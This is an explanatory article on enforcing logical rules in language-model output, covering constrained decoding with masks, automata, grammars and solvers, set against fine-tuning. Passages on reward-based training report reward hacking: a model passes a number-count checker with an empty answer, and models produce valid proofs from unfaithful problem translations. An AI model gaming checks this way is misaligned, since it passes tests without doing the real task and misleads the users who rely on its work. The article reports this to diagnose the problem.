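# Controlling language models with logical rules at generation time versus fine-tuning

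## What it means for a language model to follow a rule

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. Many uses place formal requirements on that text. A request to a weather service has to follow that service's exact syntax, a database query has to parse, and a product description may have to contain certain words or avoid others. Models trained to follow instructions still sometimes break such requirements. Two broad ways to make them comply are to have a second program check or score candidate words while the model writes, and to train the model further until it produces compliant text on its own.

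A rule may be hard, meaning it must hold in every output, or soft, meaning it only makes words that fit it more likely. A hard rule requires a way to tell whether a text complies. A checker is a program that does this by reading the finished text and returning true or false.

### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "so long and thanks for", after which their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. Strictly, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but a 12-word German sentence in the same book is split into 27 tokens.

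Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Sampling picks the next token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get new probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it can miss a very probable text that begins with a less probable word. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the method's main drawback. Beam search reduces the problem by extending several partial texts at once.

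A neural network computes the probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which shifts the weights so that similar texts become more probable. To teach a rule this way, a developer might fine-tune the network on a few thousand texts that pass the checker.

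Reinforcement learning needs no such collection. The model writes several outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update raises the probability of the outputs that scored well and lowers that of the others. The score can come from a checker or from a reward model, which is a network trained on human or AI judgments. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical arrangement. It trains one copy of the model, the "policy", and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. A penalty helps keep the policy's output probabilities close to those of the frozen copy, because training on reward alone can lead the model to produce degenerate text.

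"Base model" here means the language model before anyone imposes the rule, even if it has already been fine-tuned for other purposes.

### A sentence that must end "in the park"

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example in which the model must write a sentence that ends with "in the park". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model starts the sentence with "Prices" with probability 0.9 and "Children" with probability 0.1. The probability that the sentence then ends with "in the park" is 0.01 after "Prices", because sentences about prices rarely end that way, and 0.9 after "Children".

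Suppose the model writes 1,000 sentences and we throw away every one that breaks the rule. About 900 open with "Prices", and 9 of those follow the rule. About 100 open with "Children", and 90 of those follow it. That leaves 99 sentences.

| Opening | Base probability | Chance of the ending | Product | Share among valid sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prices" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.1% |
| "Children" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 90.9% |
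| Total | 1.0 | | 0.099 | 100% |

The base model satisfies the rule 9.9% of the time. It normally opens nine sentences in ten with "Prices", but when the ending is required, only one in eleven should open that way, which makes the other opening more likely. Greedy choice would wrongly open every sentence with "Prices", because it picks the most likely next word without considering the ending.

### The ideal constrained distribution

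The same filtering works for any hard rule. Write a(y) for the probability that the base model gives to a whole text y, and b(y) for the checker's verdict, 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. The ideal constrained distribution is then

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) b(y), summed over all texts.

Z is the probability that the base model's output satisfies the rule, which is 0.099 in the park example. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of the outputs that satisfy the rule add up to one.

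Plenty of other distributions also satisfy the rule every time. A program that prints "Children play in the park" forever does so. What singles out g is that it changes the base model as little as the rule permits, and making that precise takes a measure of change. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution p and the base model a,

KL(p‖a) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / a(y)].

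KL(p‖a) is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text is under p than under a. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order of the distributions matters. KL(a‖g) is infinite whenever the base model has any chance of breaking the rule, because g gives texts that break the rule probability zero.

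Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that g is the closest to the base model of all distributions that always satisfy the rule, and the argument is short. Take any such distribution p. It produces only valid texts, and on a valid text a(y) equals Z times g(y). Substituting this into the formula gives

KL(p‖a) = KL(p‖g) + log(1/Z).

The last term is the same for every p. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals g.

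In the park example log(1/Z) is 2.31 nats, so no method that always obeys the rule can be closer to the base model than that. The distribution that achieves this minimum largely reverses the proportions of the openings. Keeping "Prices" at 90% and making every sentence end in the park, with sentences otherwise in their old proportions, gives a divergence of 4.16 nats, because nine sentences in ten now have an ending that the base model would have given them one time in a hundred. Dropping "Prices" altogether gives a divergence of 2.41 nats, which is much lower but still above the minimum.

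Another attraction of g is that it leaves the odds between any two valid texts unchanged. To take an example from Kim and colleagues, suppose the base model assigns 100 times as much probability to the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to the same sentence with Africa. If both sentences pass the checker, the ratio remains 100 under g, so a rule about form does not distort what the model has learned about potatoes. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) built an earlier training method on the general idea of meeting a constraint while staying as near as possible to the original model.

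The distribution g is not the best one for every purpose. It keeps the base model's mistakes, because a false sentence that passes the checker keeps its odds relative to the other sentences that pass. It also doesn't preserve anything that the rule and the prompt leave out. Here g puts 91% of its probability on sentences about children, so someone who wants a sentence about prices has to add that subject to the rule, which lowers Z from 0.099 to 0.009. Tuccio and colleagues train towards a different target because they consider the probability of a whole text an imperfect proxy for its quality. Still, g is a useful reference point, because it separates the change that the rule requires from the change that a particular method adds.

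Knowing the formula for g does not make it easy to generate text from it. The filtering procedure above, called rejection sampling, produces texts in exactly the right proportions, but it needs 1/Z drafts per accepted text on average, or about ten in the park example. Real rules can reject far more drafts. When Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small model, about one in 435 contained the string "amazing".

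The alternative is to build the text token by token, multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule if that token comes next. The "Product" column shows this calculation for the two openings. A real model does not supply that chance, and Zhang and colleagues point out that computing it means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Training cannot solve this problem in general. Kim and colleagues prove, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some models and rules no efficiently computable next-token model reproduces g, so practical methods approximate it.

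### Guarantees and measured rates

The satisfaction rate is the share of tested outputs that pass the checker. A guarantee covers every output the method can produce, including untested ones, so it has to come from how the method works.

The difference matters even when a test finds no violations. If 1,000 outputs contain none, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that produces a million outputs a day would have about 3,000 violations daily. This calculation also assumes that the day's requests resemble those in the test, but users who are trying to provoke a violation will send different ones.

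Fine-tuning alone cannot guarantee that a model will follow a rule, so one can only measure how often it does. Kim and colleagues note that standard fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero, so every text the base model could write remains possible, however unlikely. Blocking a token sets its probability to zero.

*ChopChop* (2025), which presents a framework for constrained decoding, calls a decoding procedure sound if every text it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if it has some chance of returning each valid text. A program that always prints the same valid sentence is sound but far from complete. The soundness guarantee covers only finished text. A model writing JSON, a common format for structured data, can keep opening brackets, each of them allowed, until it hits the token limit with none of them closed. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained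 Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a method that blocks invalid tokens but ignores the limit. In a function-calling test with a limit of 128 tokens, the method satisfied the constraint 95.4% of the time, even with 16 drafts running in parallel.

A guarantee covers only what the checker tests. If a filter for harmful text misses some of it, that text will get through and the measured satisfaction rate will still be 100%.

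### Four yardsticks

The satisfaction rate alone is a poor measure of a method's quality, as the one-sentence program shows. Evaluating a method requires three other measures as well.

The KL divergence already introduced measures closeness to the base model. For a method that always obeys the rule, this divergence is the method's distance from g plus log(1/Z). The log(1/Z) is unavoidable, so the distance from g is the useful part. The method that keeps "Prices" at 90% is 1.84 nats from g, all of which is avoidable. For a fine-tuned model that still breaks the rule occasionally, KL(p‖g) is infinite, so researchers measure KL(g‖p) instead.

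Text quality needs a separate test, because a text can pass the checker and be quite probable but still be wrong. For example, a function call can have flawless syntax but request the weather in Paris when the user asked about New York. Dang and colleagues therefore count a call as correct only if it names the right function with the right arguments. For translation, researchers often use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. For stories, Zhang and colleagues used human judges and counted an output as satisfactory only if it was both fluent and compliant. This standard is stricter than the satisfaction rate as defined here, so the two figures are not comparable.

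The computation a method needs has two parts, the training done once and the work done for every output. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, count how many times the model runs per valid text, which suits methods that discard drafts. Dang and colleagues time each token. On their hardware, the slowdown relative to unconstrained generation ranged from 1.08 times for simple blocking to 10.2 times for their heaviest method. Kim and colleagues also track how many samples the training uses. A method that needs a lot of computation for training but little for each output may be the better choice for a rule that applies to millions of texts, and a poor choice for a rule needed only once.

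### Two families of methods

Generation-time methods change how tokens are chosen and leave the model's weights unchanged. Local masking, for example, gives probability zero to any token after which no valid text is possible, and rescales the rest. Other methods raise the scores of words that fit the rule, estimate how likely the text is to satisfy it later on, or discard drafts that break it. A new rule requires a new checker or set of scores, but often no further training of the model. However, these methods add computation to every output, and most need access to the model's next-token probabilities. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do the extra computation during training, so the trained model writes at its ordinary speed. It can also learn to steer towards a required ending from the first word. But a different rule may require another round of training, and some chance of a violation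 always remains. Developers can also combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a feature that produces JSON to a developer's specification. For this feature, the company both trained its models to understand complicated specifications better and constrained their output to match.

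## Writing the rule down for a decoder or a trainer

Decoders and trainers both need the rule in a form that a program can use. A trainer can work with anything that supplies good examples or scores finished texts. A decoder also has to check, before it adds a token, whether the resulting unfinished text could still be continued into a valid one. *ChopChop* calls such text "completable". No general procedure can run this test for every possible checker program, so decoders mostly rely on restricted rule languages. The more such a language can express, the harder the test tends to be.

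### Required and forbidden words

The simplest rules concern which words appear. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NEUROLOGIC DECODING*, build rules from the statement D(a), which is true if the phrase a occurs anywhere in the text. A rule for a recipe might be

(D(beef) ∨ D(steak)) ∧ D(butter) ∧ ¬D(bean)

which requires "beef" or "steak", requires "butter" and forbids "bean". The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Logicians call this layout, a series of "or" clauses joined by "and", conjunctive normal form. Any combination of the three operations has an equivalent in it. Unfinished texts are easy to judge, because a missing word can still come but a forbidden word cannot be taken back.

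These formulas cannot express where or how often a phrase occurs, or in what order phrases appear. For example, "Children in the park play football" satisfies D(in the park) but breaks the rule that the sentence must end with "in the park".

### Finite automata

Regular expressions can express position and order. The park rule becomes `.*in the park\.`, where `.*` stands for any characters and `\.` for a full stop. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) explains that every regular expression, in the mathematical sense, has an equivalent finite automaton.

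A deterministic finite automaton has five parts: a finite set of states Q, a set of symbols Σ, a start state q₀, a set of accepting states F, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It reads a text one symbol at a time and accepts the text if it finishes in a state in F. Zhang and colleagues use tokens as the symbols and give a three-state example for the rule that a text must contain "gets cold". State A is the start state, and C is the only accepting state. If each word is one token, the transitions are as follows.

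| Current state | After "gets" | After "cold" | After any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (nothing matched) | B | A | A |
| B (last word was "gets") | B | C | A |
| C (phrase found) | C | C | C |

For the sentence "It gets dark and gets cold", the automaton stays in A for "It", moves to B for "gets", and returns to A for "dark". It stays in A for "and", moves to B for the second "gets", and reaches C with "cold", so it accepts the sentence. The current state is the only information a decoder needs about the text so far. In this automaton, C is reachable from every state, so any unfinished text can be completed to satisfy the rule if there is room for two more words.

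"Not" swaps the accepting and non-accepting states. With A and B accepting instead of C, the same machine forbids "gets cold", and C becomes a non-accepting state that the machine cannot leave. "And" runs two automata side by side, treats each pair of states as a single state, and accepts if both automata accept. "Or" uses the same pairs but accepts if either automaton does.

Suppose a sentence must contain "gets cold" and, ignoring the full stop, end with "in the park". The first condition needs three states and the second needs four, one for each number of words matched so far. Only nine of the 12 possible pairs can occur, because a text whose last word is "gets" cannot also end with "in", "in the" or "in the park". Chaining automata enforces order, and Zhang and colleagues use this to fill gaps in a story while keeping the given fragments in sequence.

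A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for each level. Zhang and colleagues point out that real outputs have a maximum length, so some automaton exists for any rule. Whether that automaton is practical depends on its size.

### Why short rules can need huge automata

Each "and" can multiply the number of states. One required word needs two states, "not yet seen" and "seen", so ten required words need 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier decoding method that ran a separate beam search for each state, which made it too slow for many uses.

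A nondeterministic automaton can be much smaller than an equivalent deterministic one. It may have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a text if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Converting it to a deterministic automaton means creating a state for each set of states it could be in at once, so n states can become as many as 2ⁿ. Few of these sets may matter in practice, but the growth can still be large. For a grammar of SQL, the standard language for database queries, Dang and colleagues needed 7,999 states for a nondeterministic automaton that reads characters and 57,263 for a deterministic one. The nondeterministic version that reads tokens has 31,858 states, and the attempt to build a deterministic one ran out of memory.

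Dang and colleagues also give a function-call schema that makes a deterministic automaton grow exponentially. The function takes optional integers x1 to xn and y1 to yn, and a call must include at least one matching pair, such as x3 and y3. If the x's come first, the automaton needs a different state for every set of x's, because each set can be completed by different y's. With n = 20 there are more than a million sets. A nondeterministic automaton can follow a separate path for each pair, and its size grew only linearly with n.

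A rule is sometimes much longer as a regular expression than as an automaton. For example, a developer might require a model to copy a passage from the user's message to reduce invented details. Koo and colleagues note that the regular expression for "any substring of this message" grows with the square of the message's length, while the automaton grows linearly. Their system therefore offers a shorthand that builds the automaton directly.

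### Grammars and schemas

A context-free grammar handles nesting through rules that refer to themselves. The rule

S → [ S ] | nothing

produces any number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones. The matching machine is a push-down automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack: it adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. According to Koo and colleagues, deterministic machines of this kind cover the syntax of most programming languages.

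A JSON schema lists an output's fields with their types and permitted values, for example `"CPU": "i5", "i7" or "i9"`. It is much more specific than the general JSON grammar, which accepts any well-formed object. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares enforcing each of them on 100 requests, each with its own schema. Enforcing the general grammar produced more exactly correct answers than no enforcement, and enforcing the schema produced significantly more than that. However, the script that converted schemas into grammars failed on some of them.

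Context-free grammars cannot require three runs of letters to have equal length, as in "aabbcc". More practically, they cannot ensure that a program uses each variable according to its type. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) gives this limit as one reason code can satisfy the grammar and still be invalid.

### Logic beyond grammar

First-order logic adds "there is" and "for every". Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, write a rule for choosing the next word x:

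R(x) ← ∃c ∈ C: ¬Y(c) ∧ Rel(x, c)

The rule favours a next word x if x is related to a required concept c that the text has not yet covered. For example, it favours "learning" when "classroom" is still missing. Because the rule describes helpful next words rather than valid finished texts, it cannot express a hard constraint on its own.

Answer Set Grammars attach logical conditions to a context-free grammar. Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2025), in *SEM-CTRL*, use one to require equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. The context-free part builds the text from three runs of letters, and added rules count the letters in each run. One of the conditions is

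`:- size(X)@1, not size(X)@2`

The symbol `:-` means "reject if", so this condition rejects any text whose first and second runs differ in size. Another condition compares the first run with the third in the same way. Conditions can also refer to facts about a situation. For example, a condition in a block-stacking puzzle can forbid picking up a block while the hand is full.

The language a rule is written in can greatly change the measured satisfaction rate. On three string tasks of this kind, 99% of the outputs from an unconstrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied the context-free grammar, but only 39% satisfied the full rule.

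This extra power requires rule writers to know both grammars and logic programming, and checking can take exponential time in the worst case. The language also has no built-in way to treat a condition as partly true. Albinhassan and colleagues separate validity from correctness, since picking up a block and putting it down again breaks no rule but doesn't solve the puzzle. They use a separate search to reach the goal, because putting it in the grammar would require a new grammar for each puzzle.

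Formulas for a solver can relate fields and numbers directly. Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, configure a laptop under rules such as

GPU = dedicated → BATTERY = extended

and a similar rule that an i7 or i9 processor needs at least 16 GB of memory. An i7 machine with 8 GB, a dedicated graphics chip and a standard battery has a permitted value in every field, but breaks both rules. This example has only 108 possible configurations, so one could list the valid ones in an automaton. The advantage of formulas is that they stay short as fields multiply, and can cover unbounded numbers, as in x + y < 4. However, they apply only to named values that a program can identify in the text. The user's wish for a "gaming laptop" stays in the prompt.

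When a rule depends on a changing situation, a program can track that situation. *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) does this for chess moves and steps in logical proofs, and blocks only illegal moves and unsound steps.

### Characters and tokens

People usually write these rules in terms of characters, but models produce tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those in the rules. A parser divides the call `foo(x="bar")` into the function name, brackets, variable, equals sign and quoted string. A model may have a single token `x="`, which contains a variable, an equals sign and the start of a string. A decoder could block every token that crosses one of the parser's boundaries, but Koo and colleagues warn that this can make the text worse.

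They instead convert the character automaton into one that reads tokens. For each state, the conversion runs every token's characters through the original automaton. If the characters lead to another state without breaking the rule, the new automaton gets a direct transition for that token. Under the rule "one or more copies of *foo*, then *d*", the token "food" goes straight from the start to acceptance. Grammars need similar treatment. In an example from *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the token "aba" completes one grammar symbol and begins another.

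The conversion cannot supply missing tokens. If a rule allows hexadecimal numbers but the vocabulary contains only the digits 0 to 9, the model can never produce the letters. The same text can also have several tokenisations, such as "foo" or "f" followed by "oo", and the converted automaton accepts them all. Training mostly uses the tokeniser's standard tokenisation, so a model may have had little exposure to the others. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) shows how to build an automaton that accepts only the standard one.

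### What a trainer receives

Training can avoid most of this machinery, but it leaves more of the rule unstated. This is clearest when training on example outputs, because a model can learn anything they have in common. In the park example, ten out of eleven valid sentences open with "Children". A model trained on them could raise its satisfaction rate from 9.9% to 90% by always opening with that word, without learning anything about endings. Lu and colleagues call this under-specification. They report that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of recipes still added ingredients that were not on the list. In another of their tests, ten times as much training data improved rule-following only modestly. GPT-2 is now very old, but a better model would not remove the ambiguity, which is in the examples.

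A checker used as a reward tests the rule exactly but measures nothing else about the answer. In the formula for the ideal constrained distribution, a(y)b(y)/Z, the checker supplies only b(y). *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that passed its checker but was poor. Asked to answer a question using exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed. AI judges gave this answer 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the number rule. When Yoon and colleagues trained smaller models with checkers as the reward, average rule satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, even though the training included a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

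Many checkers also cover only part of the rule. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes every available test may still have a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a reason to trust failures more than passes.

Graded preferences can cover qualities that no one knows how to formalise, such as whether an answer is helpful. Yoon and colleagues mention earlier work that added a reward model trained on preferences to discourage empty but compliant answers. But a preference for one answer over another doesn't include the reason for it, so the reward model has to infer from many comparisons whether the rule mattered, and nothing in them marks the rule as absolute. *VerIF* (2025) therefore uses code to check hard constraints, such as length and keywords, and a language model to judge soft ones. In its tests,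 each method was more accurate on its own kind of constraint.

A trainer can also start from a principle in ordinary language and have a model score outputs against it. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, give the example of removing posts that are both hateful and an immediate threat. The principle does not define "hateful", and a longer policy also leaves the model to work out how its conditions combine. Oh and colleagues make that second part explicit. They write one moderation policy as

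d = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

where a language model judges each condition C and a solver combines the verdicts. The solver matters most when the task is to list every combination of conditions that satisfies a policy. On that task GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations that the solver found. The judgments themselves remain fallible, so an output can pass because the model misread a condition.

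### When the formula differs from the intention

A formal rule can be stricter than its author intended. The regular expression for the park rule rejects "Children play in the park!" because it requires a full stop. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that rules accepting only part of a language's valid syntax can cut the share of working programs by up to 97%. Forbidding an optional space before an equals sign did more damage than forbidding comments. The complete grammar, by contrast, was too loose. It allowed duplicate keys, which accounted for 66 of the 102 errors one model made in 1,000 programs.

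Logical errors are harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, written for the proof checker Lean. All three pass its check that a statement is well formed. One is false because it leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. Another swaps "there is" and "for every", so it requires only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true because x can be y.

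Language models make similar mistakes when they draft rules. According to *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), they may drop "for every" or use both "like" and "likes" for one relation, which a solver treats as two relations. Much of the evidence comes from linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how systems should behave over a sequence of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o read "unless" in an aerospace requirement as a simple "not", when it meant "until a condition occurs". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, and models often formalised only one half of it.

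Enforcing a grammar on the formulas ensures that their syntax is valid, but not that their meaning is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) both constrain the translator's output this way and measure how often the result is equivalent to the correct formula. They use different test sets, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Translator | Well-formed | Intended meaning |
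|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The study's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with the full system | 92.8% | 38.5% |

Those models are old or small, but GPT-5.2 also struggled. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), it mistranslated 50.3% of the sentences in each of two groups and, surprisingly, 64.9% in the third, whose formulas were the least nested. Results are better for clearly structured requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* reports that models often succeed within a few attempts if the text separates neatly into a trigger, a response and a time span.

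Some sentences have no single correct translation, which *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) attributes to the ambiguity of ordinary language. The rule's author has to decide whether a sentence that ends in "in the park!" meets the park rule, because a better translator cannot settle it. A solver will not detect the wrong choice either. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports cases in which models produced valid proofs from unfaithful translations of the problem.

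Testing a draft rule on labelled outputs can expose many of these errors. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour, 2026) has a language model draft checkers in Python, then refines them against outputs already labelled as good or bad. Refinement raised the checkers' F1 score for predicting the labels by up to 55 points out of 100; F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. For a handwritten rule, the most useful test cases are near misses, such as a sentence that mentions the park in the middle, and valid but unusual texts, such as one that ends with an exclamation mark if the author means to allow it.

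## Blocking tokens that would break the rule

A decoder can enforce a rule written as an automaton or a grammar. Before the model generates each token, the decoder removes the tokens that would break the rule, usually by local masking.

### Local masking

Write a(x | s) for the probability that the base model gives to token x after the text so far, s. Local masking replaces it with

q(x | s) = a(x | s) c(sx) / M(s), where M(s) = Σ a(x | s) c(sx), summed over all tokens.

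Here sx is the text with x added, and c(sx) is 1 if some valid text, of any length, begins with sx and 0 otherwise. M(s) is the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the rule allows. As a procedure, each step goes like this:

1. The model computes a probability for every token.
2. The decoder finds the tokens that the rule allows. With a finite automaton these depend only on the current state, so the decoder can prepare a list for each state in advance.
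3. The decoder sets every other probability to zero and divides the rest by M(s).
4. It picks a token, adds it to the text and moves the automaton to its next state.

The token that ends the text follows the same procedure, and the rule allows it only if the text already passes the checker.

Suppose the output must be a JSON object or list, so it has to begin with `{` or `[`. The model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, and spreads the other 0.92 over openings such as "Here is". The feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed tokens, is 0.08. Masking the other tokens and dividing by 0.08 raises the probabilities of `{` and `[` to 0.75 and 0.25.

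Masking guarantees that after every step, at least one valid text begins with what the model has written so far. It blocks the ending token unless the text is already valid, so any text that the model finishes is valid. It also never blocks a token that can lead to a valid text, so with sampling, the model can still write every valid text that the base model could. However, masking does not guarantee that the model will finish the text, or that valid texts will appear in the same proportions as under the base model.

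### Running out of tokens

In the example where the text must end with "in the park", any unfinished text can still be continued to meet the rule. Local masking therefore blocks only the end-of-text token, and only while the text ends with other words. If the model has finished a sentence about prices, it has to keep writing until it happens to produce "in the park" or reaches the token limit with the rule still unmet.

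OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide describes JSON mode, an older feature that enforces only general JSON syntax. If the prompt does not tell the model to write JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. JSON permits whitespace between symbols, so no single token breaks the rule.

Dang and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure occurs in their function-call test. They ran several drafts of each call in parallel, repeatedly dropping some and copying others according to their weights. With four drafts, local masking satisfied the JSON rule 95.26% of the time, barely less than the 95.4% with 16 drafts. With a Python-like syntax for the same calls, the rate was 98.12% with four drafts and 99.20% with 16. Budget-aware masking reached 100% in all four settings.

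### Budget-aware masking

Budget-aware masking uses a stricter test than c(sx). It allows a token only if the text can still become valid within the tokens that remain. The method needs the rule to be expressed as a finite automaton, and it combines two passes over the automaton's states.

The backward pass can run before the model writes anything. It starts with no tokens left, when only accepting states are good enough. With one token left, a state is good enough if it is accepting, since the text can stop there, or if some token leads from it to an accepting state. The pass repeats this step for two tokens left, three, and so on up to the token limit.

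At each generation step, the forward pass takes every candidate token and finds the states the automaton could be in after reading it. There is only one such state unless the automaton is nondeterministic, in which case there may be several. The decoder allows the token if at least one of these states is on the backward pass's list for the number of tokens that will then remain.

If we again ignore the full stop, the automaton for the park rule has four states, numbered by how many words of "in the park" the text so far ends with. If each word is one token, the backward pass gives this table.

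| Tokens left | States from which the text can still become valid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

Suppose the limit is eight tokens and the model has written "Prices rose sharply again last". The automaton is in state 0 with three tokens left, just enough for "in the park". After the next token, the automaton must be in state 1, 2 or 3, and only "in" takes it there, so the mask blocks every other token. The mask then forces "the" and "park" in the same way. The output, "Prices rose sharply again last in the park", satisfies the rule but doesn't make sense.

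Thus a text that is guaranteed to finish may still be bad. When Dang and colleagues generated database queries with a single draft, about the same share were correct under budget-aware masking (59.0%) as under local masking (59.8%). The guarantee also holds only if at least one valid text fits within the limit. In the park example, a limit of two tokens would rule out every first word.

Dang and colleagues store the automaton's transitions as matrices of zeros and ones, so a graphics processor can test the whole vocabulary at once. Generation took only about 2% longer per token than with local masking.

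### The wrong proportions

Neither kind of masking accounts for how likely a valid ending is. With enough tokens left, both "Prices" and "Children" can begin a valid sentence, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. As a result, 90% of outputs open with "Prices", compared with 9% under the ideal constrained distribution.

Multiplying the formula for local masking over all the steps of a valid text y shows where the error comes from:

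q(y) = a(y) / (M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ), whereas g(y) = a(y) / Z.

The ideal distribution g multiplies the probability of every valid text by the same factor, 1/Z. With masking, the factor varies by text and is largest for texts that passed through steps with little feasible mass. In the park example, 1/Z is 10.1. If every text gets to finish, masking multiplies the total probability of valid sentences that open with "Prices" by 100, from 0.009 to 0.9, but multiplies the total for "Children" by only 1.1. The divergence of 1.84 nats from g calculated earlier comes entirely from the probabilities of these openings.

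Dang and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1.

| Text | Feasible mass at each step | Probability under local masking | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1, 1, ½ | ¼ | ⅓ |
| 010 | 1, 1, ½ | ¼ | ⅓ |
| 100 | 1, ½, ½ | ½ | ⅓ |

The mask allows a text to begin with either 0 or 1 because each has at least one valid continuation. It does not account for there being two valid texts that begin with 0 and only one that begins with 1.

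The distortion is small when the feasible mass stays close to 1 at every step, meaning the model would nearly always have followed the rule anyway. It therefore helps to describe the required format in the prompt as well as enforce it. The service described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation does this automatically by adding format instructions to each request. When the model's usual output doesn't fit the rule, correcting the proportions requires a look-ahead, which is an estimate of the chance that the rule will be met after each possible token.

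### When a grammar is not enough

For rules that go beyond a grammar, the difficult part is computing c. The shortcut of blocking a token only if it immediately breaks a rule can fail, as the laptop example from Previti and colleagues shows. Besides the two rules given earlier (a dedicated graphics chip requires an extended battery, and an i7 or i9 processor requires at least 16 GB of memory), the example has a third rule that at least 16 GB of memory requires an extended battery.

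Suppose the model chooses a standard battery and then an i7. Neither choice breaks a rule, but every memory option now will, because 8 GB breaks the processor rule and 16 or 32 GB breaks the battery rule.

In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) had three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, write short programs that answer questions about a scene. Their decoder maintains a graph of the finished and expected parts of the program, and blocks tokens that would violate conditions on types, numbers of inputs and structure. With this decoder, 73% to 80% of programs met all these conditions, up from 49% to 61% with a grammar alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures come from dead ends, where no valid program is possible any more. The decoder cannot backtrack, so it stops with an invalid output.

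### Letting a solver compute the remaining values

Previti and colleagues avoid dead ends with a system called SureGen, which uses a solver to look for complete solutions before each choice. Its forward version fills in the fields in a fixed order, repeating four steps:

1. The solver takes the rules and the values chosen so far, and computes which values of the next field still occur in at least one complete valid configuration.
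2. If only one value remains, SureGen fills it in without calling the model.
3. Otherwise, SureGen writes a small grammar that accepts exactly the remaining values, and the model chooses one of them under that grammar.
4. SureGen adds the choice to the rules, for example as CPU = i7, and moves on to the next field.

Previti and colleagues trace these steps for a prompt that asks for a gaming laptop.

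| Field | Options | Removed by the solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | i5, i7 or i9 | none | i7 |
| RAM | 8, 16 or 32 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| GPU | integrated or dedicated | none | dedicated |
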